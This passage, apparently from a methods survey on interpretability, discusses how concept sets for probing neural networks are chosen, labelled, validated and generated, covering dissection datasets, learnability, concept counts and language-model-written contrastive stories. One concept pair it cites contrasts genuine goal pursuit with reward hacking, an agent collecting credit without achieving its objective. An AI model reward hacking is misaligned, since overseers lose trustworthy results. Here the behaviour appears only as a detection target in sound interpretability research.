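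Rules tend to leave out the cases that are hard to compute. In Hex, an empty cell is "dead" if filling it cannot affect the result, whichever player does so. Identifying dead cells is difficult in general, so the concept set includes only known patterns where it is easy. AlphaZero represented dead cells less clearly than most of the other concepts, and at the end of training it still played in them in a quarter of the tests. As Lovering and colleagues point out, a wasted move does AlphaZero no harm if the result stays the same. A concept worth teaching to human players can therefore have little value to a network that trains only on results.

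### Scales from psychology

Psychologists have spent decades defining and measuring traits, so their questionnaires are an obvious source of concepts for language models. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) uses the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. The inputs are the 60 short statements of a standard questionnaire, each labeled with the trait it helps to measure.

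These labels are free and come from specialists, but there are very few of them. Harada and Hamada trained each probe on 59 of the 60 statements, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every statement. In all the language models they examined, accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then stayed high.

Two features of the study limit what this result shows. Psychologists calculate a person's trait from their ratings of how well each statement describes them, but the label in this study records only which scale a statement belongs to. A statement about being talkative and one about being quiet would both count as "extraversion", because both help to measure it. The probe therefore detects that a statement is about extraversion, but cannot tell an extravert from an introvert. The prompt also listed the five trait names and told the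 model to choose one, so the model was already sorting the statements into the same five groups when the researchers recorded its activations.

Other researchers had found signs of personality mainly in later layers, when models were answering in character. Harada and Hamada think the tasks explain the difference, since recognising a description of a trait may require less processing than displaying it. A set labelled "extraversion" could be about either recognising or displaying the trait, so researchers have to specify which.

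A scale also comes with a theory of how its concepts are related. Psychologists group agreeableness and conscientiousness under a broader factor called stability because people's scores on the two are correlated. The neurons that Harada and Hamada found for these two traits overlapped relatively little, while those for extraversion overlapped more with several other traits. This doesn't contradict the psychology, which describes differences between people, but it gives researchers a reason not to assume that concepts that are correlated in people will share neurons in a network. However, the method looked for neurons that separate one trait from the other four, so it was likely to miss neurons that respond to two traits at once.

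### Open vocabularies

By 2025, some image models could outline things that a user described in words, including kinds of object that had not appeared in their training data. This made it possible to repeat Network Dissection without a collection like Broden. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses such a model to assign each pixel to the best-fitting concept from a list the user writes. A search then combines up to three concepts into formulas, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", to find the one whose regions overlap most with the regions where a neuron is active.

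On photographs that already had human outlines, the model's outlines worked about as well. At the neurons' strongest activations, the average overlap was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. Yet the two methods agreed on only 56% of the concepts in their formulas at this level. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player", but others were errors, as when the model labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. So similar overlap scores don't show that two sets of labels lead to the same interpretation.

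The method is most useful where no human outlines exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested it on a network that identifies bird species. The older approach, which uses general photographs that people have outlined, gave "pool table" and "car" among the best matches for some of the network's neurons. These matches had overlaps of 0.33 and 0.22, well above the average, although neither concept is relevant to telling birds apart. A concept set can therefore produce high scores even when it does not suit the network.

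La Rosa and Gilpin then wrote a list with bird species, colours, shapes and body parts. A hundred people rated the relevance of the resulting explanations at 4.30 out of 5, against 1.51 for those based on the general photographs. The explanations from the new list scored lower, at 3.32, for how well they fitted the images. A model with a fixed vocabulary scored 3.83 on the same measure, probably because it often produced labels such as "bird", which are hard to fault but reveal little about what a neuron distinguishes.

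The bird list was refined repeatedly, and La Rosa and Gilpin expect that adapting it further to other outlining models would improve the results. They illustrate this kind of refinement with a neuron that seemed to respond to shop windows. The original list had no entry for shop windows, so the search selected "brand name". After they added the missing concepts, the search selected those instead and the overlap increased. They argue that the explanation stays faithful because the user edits only the list, and the search does not select a new concept that fits worse than the old ones.

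Checking whether a new concept improves the fit filters out bad suggestions, but it can still accept concepts that fit by chance, because the user thinks of them while looking at the same activating images used for the check. Fresh images would provide a fairer test. Adding a concept can also change the labels for existing ones, because the model assigns each pixel to only one concept from the same part of the list. For example, adding "shop window" may take pixels away from "window", so researchers should record which version of the list produced each result.

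Some researchers ask a language model to write the list as well. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) mentions this as an inexpensive source of broad concept labels. It saves time, but the list then reflects what the language model produces most readily, and a reader can't easily tell why an entry is missing. Bykov and colleagues raise a similar objection to every method that relies on an extra model, because that model may be as hard to explain as the network under study.

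### Concepts found in the network

All these routes start with a predefined list of concepts. Dalvi and colleagues argue that such a list gives a narrow view of what a model has learned, and that people's biases in choosing the concepts can make the interpretation misleading. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) make the same complaint about earlier studies of AlphaZero.

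To avoid this, Dalvi and colleagues began with BERT's activations. They took about 210,000 words from news sentences, recorded a vector for each word in its context, and grouped similar vectors into 1,000 clusters. Then they compared the clusters in the last layer with existing linguistic tags, counting a match when at least 90% of the words in a cluster had the same tag. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, patterns of capital letters matched 23%, and no other tagset matched more than 10%. When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad groups, the share rose to 50%, so BERT's clusters follow grammar to some extent but not its finer divisions.

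The clusters also contained distinctions missing from the tags. Decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money formed separate clusters, although the standard tagset has a single tag for both. A third cluster grouped "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper" and "Maid". A researcher who cares about fairness would want to know about that stereotype, but would not expect to find it with a list of grammatical categories.

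The usual objection is that people still have to name what the method discovers. Three annotators examined 279 of BERT's clusters, along with the sentences the words came from. They found 243 meaningful and gave them 174 different labels. Their agreement on whether a cluster was meaningful (Fleiss' kappa of 0.61) was lower than the annotators' agreement on envy. They left the other 36 clusters unnamed, and Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may reflect relations that people cannot grasp. Naming is therefore most likely to exclude the concepts most foreign to human thinking, which are the main reason for using discovery.

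People also make choices earlier in the process. Dalvi and colleagues chose news text, settled on 1,000 clusters after some trials, and left out function words such as "the" and any word that occurred more than ten times. Because naming clusters is laborious, the annotators worked on the last layer only. Different text or a different number of clusters would have produced a different set.

This reply is correct, but the two approaches are still not equivalent. If a predefined list omits a concept, the results will not show that it is missing. When annotators give a discovered cluster a poor name, however, its words remain available for someone else to read and name better. Discovery is therefore better at finding omissions, though it still depends on human judgement.

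Schut and colleagues found a way to identify concepts without naming them. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions connected with its plans, and kept those that contained information absent from human games and that a second AI system could learn to use. They represented each remaining concept as a set of example positions. In one position, most players would capture on the kingside, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the queenside. Four top grandmasters tried to find the right moves in positions like these, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar ones, and then all did better on a new set.

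Teaching a concept is a stricter test than naming it, because a plausible label is not enough to find the right move. Four people are a small sample, though, and the test is hard to repeat in other fields. Few have experts of this standard, and a study of envy, for example, would have no independent check like the one chess has for whether a move is good.

More recent work combines the two approaches. Hill and colleagues begin with a few broad concepts that people have labelled and look for narrower ones inside them. Their method, Concept Splitting, works on a type of network that learns to predict named concepts on the way to its final answer and computes a separate vector for each of them. Suppose one of the concepts is "contains vegetables":

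1. The researchers run the trained network on its training images and collect the vectors for "contains vegetables".
2. They separate the images in which the network detects vegetables from those in which it does not.
3. They train a sparse autoencoder on each group, and treat every direction it learns as a possible sub-concept.
4. They label an image 1 for the sub-concept if it activates the direction, and 0 if it does not.
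5. Experts look at the images that activate the direction most strongly and give it a name, such as "contains onions".

This reduces labelling, since nobody has to mark onions and carrots in thousands of images. But the narrower concepts still depend on the broad ones that people chose. By definition, a sub-concept occurs only where its parent is present or only where its parent is absent, so a property that occurs in both cases, such as bright lighting, does not qualify. Any mistakes the network makes about vegetables also affect how the images are divided in the second step.

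The names also need checking, because Korznikov and colleagues got plausible descriptions even from partly random autoencoders. Images whose contents are known exactly help with this. Hill and colleagues built a set of computer-generated kitchens, where the program that draws each scene also records what is in it. They report that the method finds interpretable sub-concepts that were missing from the training labels.

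Labeling examples by a network's activations also makes probing circular. If a direction in the activations determines which images count as "contains onions", a probe on the same activations will score well, but that score is not evidence that the network has learned the concept. Before a discovered concept goes into a concept set, someone has to define it and label new examples without looking at the activations.

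## Checking that a concept set suits the model and the reader

A concept set with clear definitions and careful labels can still be wrong for a particular study. The labelled inputs may differ too much from the network's training data, the concepts may be too hard to detect, or there may be more of them than a person can use. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Fong and colleagues, 2022; published at CVPR 2023) examines all three problems in image networks. It evaluates explanations such as "the network chose 'bathroom' because of the toilet". Some of its criticisms apply less strongly to a probing study, which would make only the weaker claim that the activations carry information about toilets.

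### The labelled data

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two of the collections inside Broden, using 19,733 images from ADE20k and then 10,103 from Pascal. Their simplest method predicts the network's answer from the human labels alone. The concepts that counted most towards a prediction of "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

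Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran Network Dissection, and 123 neurons received a label from both collections. The main text gives 60 as the number with very different labels, but the appendix gives 69 and lists that many neurons. The lower figure is not explained, and leaving out the seven neurons that matched both of their labels would give 62. The 60 is probably a slip, so the better figure is 69, or 56%. Even that depends on judgement, since it includes two neurons whose label only changed from "car" to "bus".

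Neuron 239 changed from "pool table" to "horse". Its overlap with each concept was as follows:

| Concept | Overlap on ADE20k | Overlap on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Pool table | 0.069 | 0.0 |
| Horse | 0.011 | 0.171 |

Network Dissection computes a neuron's overlap with every concept on the list and labels the neuron with the highest-scoring one, provided the score is at least 0.04. If the images contain no pool tables, "pool table" scores zero and the next-best concept becomes the label. A neuron that responds to any bulky shape on sturdy legs might therefore be labeled "pool table" when tested on photographs of furnished rooms and "horse" when tested on photographs of animals, and both labels would be wrong. Nobody has shown that neuron 239 works like this, but if it did, the procedure would produce the same pair of labels.

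Another possibility is that the neuron responds to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by computing the overlap between each neuron and its Pascal label on ADE20k, and between the neuron and its ADE20k label on Pascal. Only seven of the 69 neurons reached an overlap of 0.04 for both concepts on the same dataset, so they concluded that neurons with two meanings were not the main cause.

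That count is probably too low, because a rare concept can't score well on this measure. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 image patches and only 20 patches in the collection show a horse. Even if the neuron responds to all 20, the overlap is 20 / 1,000 = 0.02. Mismatched names also seem to lower the count. For 18 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label is "bus", "train" or "airplane", and its overlap on ADE20k is always 0.0. The ADE20k names appear to be "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane", so the test compared these neurons with labels that ADE20k hardly contains.

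Concept vectors also differed between the collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear probes for 32 concepts that occur in at least 1% of the images in both collections. The probes worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.087. (The main text's figure of 0.078 is the median.) For "sofa", the AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.91 and the cosine was −0.009. Two random directions in a 512-neuron layer like this one usually have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09. The vectors do seem weakly related, since 29 of the 32 cosines are positive.

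Two probes for sofas can differ even if the network represents sofas in only one way. Pahde and colleagues showed with simulated activations that a linear classifier's direction shifts to cancel out whatever else varies in the data, even when the concept's own direction stays fixed. In the earlier envy example, the probe used the weights (2, −1) to cancel out story length. In a second collection, envy might have the same effect while the main nuisance is first-person narration, which raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2 by the same amount. Cancelling that out requires weights like (1, 1). The cosine between the two probes is only 0.32, although envy shifts the activations identically in both collections. With 512 neurons, there are many more nuisances to cancel.

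A low cosine between concept vectors from two collections needs to be compared with how much the vector varies when the collection stays the same. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) draws the negative examples ten times and compares the ten vectors. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) similarly compares vectors for one concept across different random sets of images. If vectors from the same collection disagree, the change of collection explains little of the low cosine. Repeating the comparison with difference-of-means vectors would also help, since they are less sensitive to irrelevant variation.

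Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that differing base rates, the shares of images that show each concept, are one reason the explanations changed. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal but only 0.5% of ADE20k. Their other example is weaker, since chairs appear in 13.5% and 16.7%. Base rates also determine how precisely a study can measure a concept. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a margin of error for AUROC:

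margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2 × p × (1 − p) × n) )

Here n is the number of images, p is the concept's base rate, and δ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the margin. With δ at 5%, the margin for "dog" is 0.14 on ADE20k and 0.04 on Pascal, although ADE20k has nearly twice as many images. These are worst-case margins, so typical errors will be smaller. In simulations with a concept present in one input in a thousand, Yan and colleagues found that AUROC settled much more slowly than overlap did. Accuracy settled fastest, but it is misleading for rare concepts.

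The two collections would differ even if their base rates were equal. Bedrooms in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k shows whole rooms. To test how well each collection suited the network, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset its last layer and retrained it to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained network reached 63.7% on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. A bird classifier tested the same way reached 89.3% on photographs from its own dataset. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits on how many predictions a concept-based explanation could account for. The limits are rough because Pascal has fewer than 28 images per scene, so too little data may explain some of the shortfall. Still, the test needs no concept labels, so a researcher can run it on several collections before paying for labels.

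*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) supports the general point with later work on a different kind of model, a language model for code. It examines how neurons respond to elements of Python such as the "for" loop. A program generated the prompts and logged each element's surroundings, including names, nesting and length. Changing the proportions of these surroundings moved the pattern of neuron responses by a median of 2.34 times the distance between two draws from the same mixture. The mix of inputs therefore affects the result even when every prompt contains the right element.

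A study has to keep the network fixed to measure the effect of the dataset. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports that the same labelling procedure confirmed 19 neurons with ADE20K and 32 with SUN2012. The two runs also used different networks, so we can't tell whether the dataset or the network caused the difference.

Yan and colleagues test how stable a neuron's label is. They draw 100 new samples from the labelled images, with repeats allowed, find the best label for each sample, and keep the smallest group of labels that covers at least 95 of the results. Their guarantee that this group contains the right concept assumes that it is on the list and clearly beats the others. Every sample comes from the same collection, so if Pascal has no pool tables, neuron 239 could be labelled "horse" all 100 times.

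A second labelled collection is therefore more informative than more samples from the first, although both may lack the same concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing labelled data that resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large labelled collections exist. La Rosa and Gilpin partly solve this problem for their bird network by writing lists of concepts and having a second model outline them in images. Researchers can now use this approach to label images much closer to the ones the network was trained on.

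### Learnability

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a scene's contents can be harder to detect in a network's activations than the scene itself, although people who explain scenes through their contents usually assume the contents are simpler. They trained linear classifiers for concepts and for scenes on activations from a ResNet18 and scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when the images that show the concept rank near the top. They adjusted the scores as if every concept and scene were equally common. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. Guessing would score well under 1% in both cases, so most of these concepts were detectable, but poorly.

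They then looked at ten random scenes and the five concepts that counted most in the explanation of each. All ten explanations included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. Three of them show what the check does:

| Scene | Concepts harder to learn than the scene | Concepts easier to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom (43.3%) | Toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%), screen door (9.6%) | None |
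| Art gallery (27.4%) | Drawing (10.8%), painting (10.5%), frame (2.5%), sculpture (0.7%) | Binder (42.6%) |
| Indoor store (20.4%) | Patty (18.5%), bookcase (13.5%), shelf (4.2%), cup (1.3%) | Shanties (72.5%) |

The argument is that a network which recognises bathrooms by their toilets must first recognise toilets. If it recognises bathrooms better than it recognises toilets, it must be using something else, and "toilet" may appear in the explanation only because most bathrooms have one. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a faithful explanation.

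This works when an explanation uses a single concept, but a network can combine several unreliable cues into a more reliable answer. Suppose every bathroom has a toilet, a sink and a bathtub, no other room has any of them, and the network detects each with 80% accuracy, making its mistakes independently. If it answers "bathroom" whenever it detects at least two of the three, it is right 89.6% of the time. The network is then using three concepts that are each harder to detect than the scene. So learnability is not strictly necessary, and the small gap between toilet and bathroom is weak evidence that the network ignores toilets.

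The check also rejects concepts that people would expect to matter. For an art gallery, it would keep "binder" and discard "painting". For an indoor store, it would keep only "shanties". An easily learned concept may have nothing to do with how the network reaches its answer.

Low scores can have other causes. Ramaswamy and colleagues included concepts with as few as 11 positive examples, and adjusting the score for rarity does not make up for a shortage of training images. Their classifiers used a late layer, which may no longer keep the details that earlier layers combined. Labelling errors, which de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found in the same collection, may also have lowered the scores for the bird attributes. The ResNet18 was trained on photographs of objects, but this mattered little, since activations from a network trained on scenes gave similar results.

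In a probing study, a low score is often the finding, so a researcher who drops every concept that the network under study represents poorly will report only successes. It is safer to use a different network to test whether a concept can be learned, or to ask people whether they can see it in the images, and to treat a very low score as a reason to inspect the labels.

Relevance is a better reason to include a concept, because researchers can judge it before looking at any activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call a concept relevant if knowing about it can ever help with the network's task, as a yellow belly helps to identify a hooded warbler. Their probes did significantly worse on irrelevant concepts and needed more training examples for them. Including both relevant and irrelevant concepts therefore also lets researchers check whether a high probe score is meaningful.

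### The number of concepts

Some explanation methods use all of Broden's 1,197 concepts. To find out how many a person can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online. Each participant looked at a photograph and guessed which of four scenes the network had chosen. One group saw ten example photographs for each scene. The others ticked the concepts present in the photograph, and the page updated a score for each scene as they did so.

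| What participants saw | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Accuracy in predicting the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With longer lists, participants missed more of the concepts and spent less time on each. For the concept groups, the researchers counted the scene that scored highest on the ticked concepts as the participant's answer. They had chosen photographs for which perfect ticking would always give the right scene, so accuracy was about 64% rather than 100% entirely because of mistakes in recognizing concepts. Participants shown example photographs were nearly as accurate and took less time. Individual results had standard deviations above 20 percentage points in every group,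 so the small differences in accuracy mean little.

The suggested ceiling of 32 concepts comes from a different part of the study, which measured preferences. Participants saw a chart of how many of the network's predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would account for, and chose the one they preferred. In total, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. These preferences depend on how much accuracy the chart showed for each extra concept. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts, so the study does not show that performance collapses beyond 32. The same preferences could also support a lower ceiling, since 73% of participants chose 16 or fewer.

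The participants were also all members of the public looking at everyday scenes, rather than experts working in their own field. Doctors reading a list of diagnoses might manage more than 32, because they know the terms and can skip whole groups at a glance.

In automated uses, researchers can test more concepts than a person sees. For example, a program can check 1,000 concepts and show a reader the eight that matter for one input. The limit for human readers should apply only to those eight.

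False alarms also limit how many concepts automated monitoring can use. If each probe wrongly fires on 1% of inputs and the errors are independent, a set of 32 concepts will raise at least one false alarm on 28% of inputs. A set of 1,000 will raise ten per input on average. The designers then have to set stricter cut-offs, which miss more real cases, or remove concepts that nobody would act on. The right number of concepts depends on how many alarms people have time to investigate.

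Lengthening the concept list makes a statistical search only slightly less precise. The margin of error that Yan and colleagues derive has to hold for every concept at once, and going from 32 concepts to 1,000 widens it by only 22% for concepts of the same frequency. Quality is a bigger problem, because someone has to define each concept and check its labels, and a list of 1,000 is likely to contain many that nobody has examined closely. A longer list can also change a neuron's selectivity, because selectivity is a share of the neuron's total association with the whole set.

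### What to record

Wilam argues that a reading of a model's neurons counts as a measurement only if it comes with a description of the inputs, a unit, the results of checks run beforehand and, for comparisons across training, the smallest change it can detect. Most probing studies could meet a similar standard by publishing the following:

- The concept list with a version number, a definition for each concept, and any synonyms that the researchers merged or left separate.
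- The source of the inputs, how the researchers selected them, and how they differ from the network's training data.
- The number of positive and negative examples for each concept, who or what assigned the labels, and how often annotators agreed.
- The exact network, the layer, and the probe's settings. Pahde and colleagues found that a linear classifier's direction can change with the scaling of the activations, the penalty on large weights and even the random seed.
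- How far the scores and vectors move when the researchers redraw the examples.
- The concepts that the researchers tried and dropped, with the reason for each.
- How many concepts they tested and, separately, how many a reader of the results will see.

Records for individual inputs and neurons are worth publishing too. Wilam's log of every prompt lets another researcher recompute the results for a different mixture without running the model again. Ramaswamy and colleagues printed all the neurons with their scores on both collections, and without that list readers could not settle whether 60 or 69 neurons changed their label.

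## Building examples with and without the concept

Adding a concept such as "ambition" as a column of table B requires inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it. Few collections of real text are labeled for ambition or envy, so several research groups have had language models write the examples. Three studies from 2026 describe how they did this in enough detail to copy. They differ most in whether they compare texts that show the concept with texts that lack it, with the average of many other concepts, or with texts that show a named opposite.

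### Texts that lack the concept

At the University of Toronto, Abdelwahab and colleagues built examples of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They wanted the two texts in each pair to differ only in the concept, so they borrowed sentence structures from books that had nothing to do with it. Once they had settled on a definition, they went through five steps:

1. Draw one to three consecutive sentences at random from books on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old works. Have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discard fragments and passages that are not about people. This left 30,000 templates.
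2. Give the definition and a template to two copies of GPT-4o. Both keep the order of subjects and verbs but change the meaning. One writes a text in which the concept is obvious, and the other writes a text to which it is irrelevant. The setting, such as sport, politics or music, changes every five examples.
3. Have GPT-4o label every text 1 or 0, using a prompt that contains only the definition and that text.
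4. Keep a pair only if its two labels differ.
5. Discard pairs in which either text contains a giveaway word stem, such as "ambit" or "aspir".

One template reads, "'I want the girls to understand this,' said Miss Anstice with decision." The positive version is "'I aim to reach a million followers this year,' announced Jake confidently." The negative version is "'I need the followers to see this,' posted Sarah with certainty." The finished sets have 15,350 texts for envy, 11,854 for ambition, 10,270 for democracy and 8,296 for investigation.

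Relabelling is needed because a generator doesn't always write what the prompt asks for. GPT-4o's labels agreed with people's more often for ambition (98%) than for envy. Agreement was 92% for investigation and democracy, but only one person labelled those texts, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

Keeping only pairs with opposite labels removes most of the remaining errors, provided each pair really has one text with the concept and one without. Suppose the labeller gets 8% of texts wrong at random. It then mislabels exactly one text in 14.7% of these pairs, which are dropped because their labels match. It mislabels both texts in 0.64% of pairs, which are kept with their labels swapped, so fewer than 1% of the surviving labels are wrong. The rule works badly on pairs where the generator put the concept into both texts, because such a pair is kept only when the labeller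 gets exactly one of them wrong.

The errors may not be random either, since GPT-4o both writes and labels the texts. If it associates ambition with a narrow range of situations, it will write about those situations and then label them as showing ambition. Human annotators would not catch this, because they judge whether each text shows ambition, not how varied the texts are as a group. The paper's appendix prints five ambition pairs, in which two of the positive texts mention start-ups and two of the negative texts are about photo albums. Five pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but one like this would help explain why the ambition probe did so well on averaged word vectors alone. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle patterns may still reveal the label, and that the training and test texts share the generator's tendencies.

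The team ran two tests to check that the probe was not simply learning the concept by itself. In the first, they randomised the training labels or inputs, and accuracy fell to about 50%. In the second, they shrank the probe by reducing each activation vector to its position along the few directions in which the activations for the templates vary most. At layer 15 of the language model Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe reached 74% with 20 weights, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. A small probe can therefore recover much of the information, although the 11-point loss from using 80 weights instead of all 4,096 is larger than the team's summary suggests. Neither test can detect a confound. For example, if start-ups appear more often in the texts labelled as showing ambition, even a probe with 20 weights can use them to predict the label.

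A test on longer stories is more informative. For each concept, a language model wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences, with the concept present only in the two sentences that join the paragraphs. On average, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. The characters and setting stay much the same throughout a story, so they are unlikely to explain the rise. However, the joining sentences may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as by moving the plot forward. Running the probe on stories whose joining sentences lack the concept would show whether this matters.

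### The average of other concepts

With a long list of related concepts, each can serve as a comparison for the rest. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used this approach on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They started from 171 emotion words and proceeded as follows:

1. Have Claude write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, on 100 topics with 12 stories each. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all.
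2. Run the stories through Claude and average each story's activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. Average over all the stories for an emotion, then subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
4. Run emotionally neutral texts through Claude and find the directions in which their activations vary most, taking enough of them to cover 50% of the variation. Remove those directions from every emotion vector.

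The subtraction cancels what all the stories have in common, such as being fiction or having a main character. It also cancels the effect of topic, because every emotion's stories use the same 100 topics. The last step corrects for other influences unrelated to emotion, which Sofroniew and colleagues had noticed in the uncorrected vectors.

In an invented example with two neurons, the average activations are (9, 8) for envy, (3, 6) for calm and (6, 4) for joy. The overall average is (6, 6), and subtracting it from the envy average gives an envy vector of (3, 2). If neutral texts vary mainly in neuron 2, the last step removes that part and leaves (3, 0). If anger, at (12, 6), replaces calm, the overall average becomes (9, 6) and the envy vector becomes (0, 2). The last step then leaves (0, 0), even though the envy stories and the network are the same as before.

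Real vectors also depend on the list. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how energetic they are). Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of their 171 vectors, which are the directions in which the vectors differ most. The first correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without chatbot training, and got 0.72 and 0.67. But when Hollowell recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation for arousal fell to 0.43. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result with 45 emotions, where arousal moved from the second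 component to the third in all six cases examined. The vectors still contained information about arousal, but the choice of emotion words affected which component it appeared in.

Removing the directions found in neutral text also carries a risk, because neutral text may vary in ways that matter for the concept. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, therefore kept both the corrected and uncorrected vectors. They used 7,417 real comments that people had labelled with one of eight emotions. The correction made the vectors better at recognising emotions but did not consistently help a probe distinguish positive from negative texts. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their main results held with or without the correction.

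To check that the vectors respond to meaning, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changes. In "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", for example, X runs from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion vectors' scores, measured just before Claude's reply, changed with the dose. None of the words in the message names a feeling, so the score of a vector that responded only to emotional vocabulary would not have changed. A vector that responds to large numbers could pass this test, but it would fail on messages in which a larger number is good news. It is harder to rule out that the vector labelled "afraid" responds to medical emergencies instead of fear.

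Another check used twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user who has just been served an eviction notice. The matching vectors activated, but the "loving" vector activated on all twelve messages. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this consistent with Claude's tendency to answer with empathy. The vector might also track people confiding in someone, which would naturally occur in stories about love. The researchers acknowledge that their vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

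### A named opposite

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, argue that a concept defines a direction only when its contrast is specified. Most of the other emotions on a typical list are unpleasant, so a vector for "calm" measured against their average mainly points from unpleasant to pleasant. A vector from "anxious" to "calm" has a more definite meaning, and it doesn't change when someone adds an emotion to the list. They therefore treat a concept and its opposite as one unit, and they built 1,036 such pairs.

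They chose concepts that matter for AI safety and sorted them into 148 classes, which range from emotional opposites (13 pairs) to ways of reasoning (36 pairs). They drafted a description of one or two sentences for each pair with the help of language models, then finalised it themselves. For example, the description for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking" contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that collects credit without achieving it. The description is the only human contribution to each pair, so a vague one affects every story based on it.

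Some pairs on the list also overlap. Compassion versus cruelty and altruism versus self-interest are separate classes, but many of their stories could belong to either. Each new pair therefore adds a question to the concept set, but answering it may not reveal a new property of the network.

Two language models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, wrote the stories. For each combination of pair, language and genre, each model invented ten situations and wrote two stories from each situation, one for each side of the pair. The two stories have the same characters and a similar course of events. With five languages, ten genres and two models, each side of each pair has 1,000 stories. The whole set of 2,072,000 stories cost about $500. There was no relabelling step like the Toronto group's, so a story's label shows only which side the model was asked to write.

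Naming an opposite defines the direction, but the direction can still mix several properties. Calm is more pleasant than anxiety, so the direction from anxious to calm also includes pleasantness. Comparing calm with excitement would hold pleasantness roughly constant, and whatever the anxious-to-calm and excited-to-calm directions have in common is a better candidate for calm. The same problem probably affects much of the list, since many pairs contrast a desirable trait with an undesirable one. A general direction from bad to good could then separate honest stories from deceptive ones and compassionate stories from cruel ones.

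Which comparison to use depends on what the probe is for. The Toronto design is the most suitable for detecting envy among ordinary texts, since most of them will involve neither envy nor its opposite. A named opposite works better for tracking whether a text moves towards honesty or deception, but it doesn't establish how a text that involves neither will score. Averaging over other concepts is convenient for comparing many emotions at once, as long as the list of concepts stays fixed.

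### How many examples are needed

The answer depends on whether the researcher wants to sort inputs or to interpret the direction. Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors from different numbers of stories and measured both how well they classified new stories and how closely independently built vectors agreed. The ranges cover the medians for three language models:

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
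|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500, kept in matched pairs | – | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories per side, then, the vectors classify well but point in quite different directions. To see why, think of each vector as the true difference between the two groups plus an error that comes from the particular stories in the sample. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a difference of means falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of comparison examples, N, increases. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true difference. This gives an approximate formula for the cosine between two vectors built from N stories per side:

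cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + k/N)

Here k measures how much individual stories vary relative to the size of the true difference. A cosine of 0.43 at eight stories implies k is about 10.6. The formula then predicts 0.92 at 128 stories, which is within the measured range.

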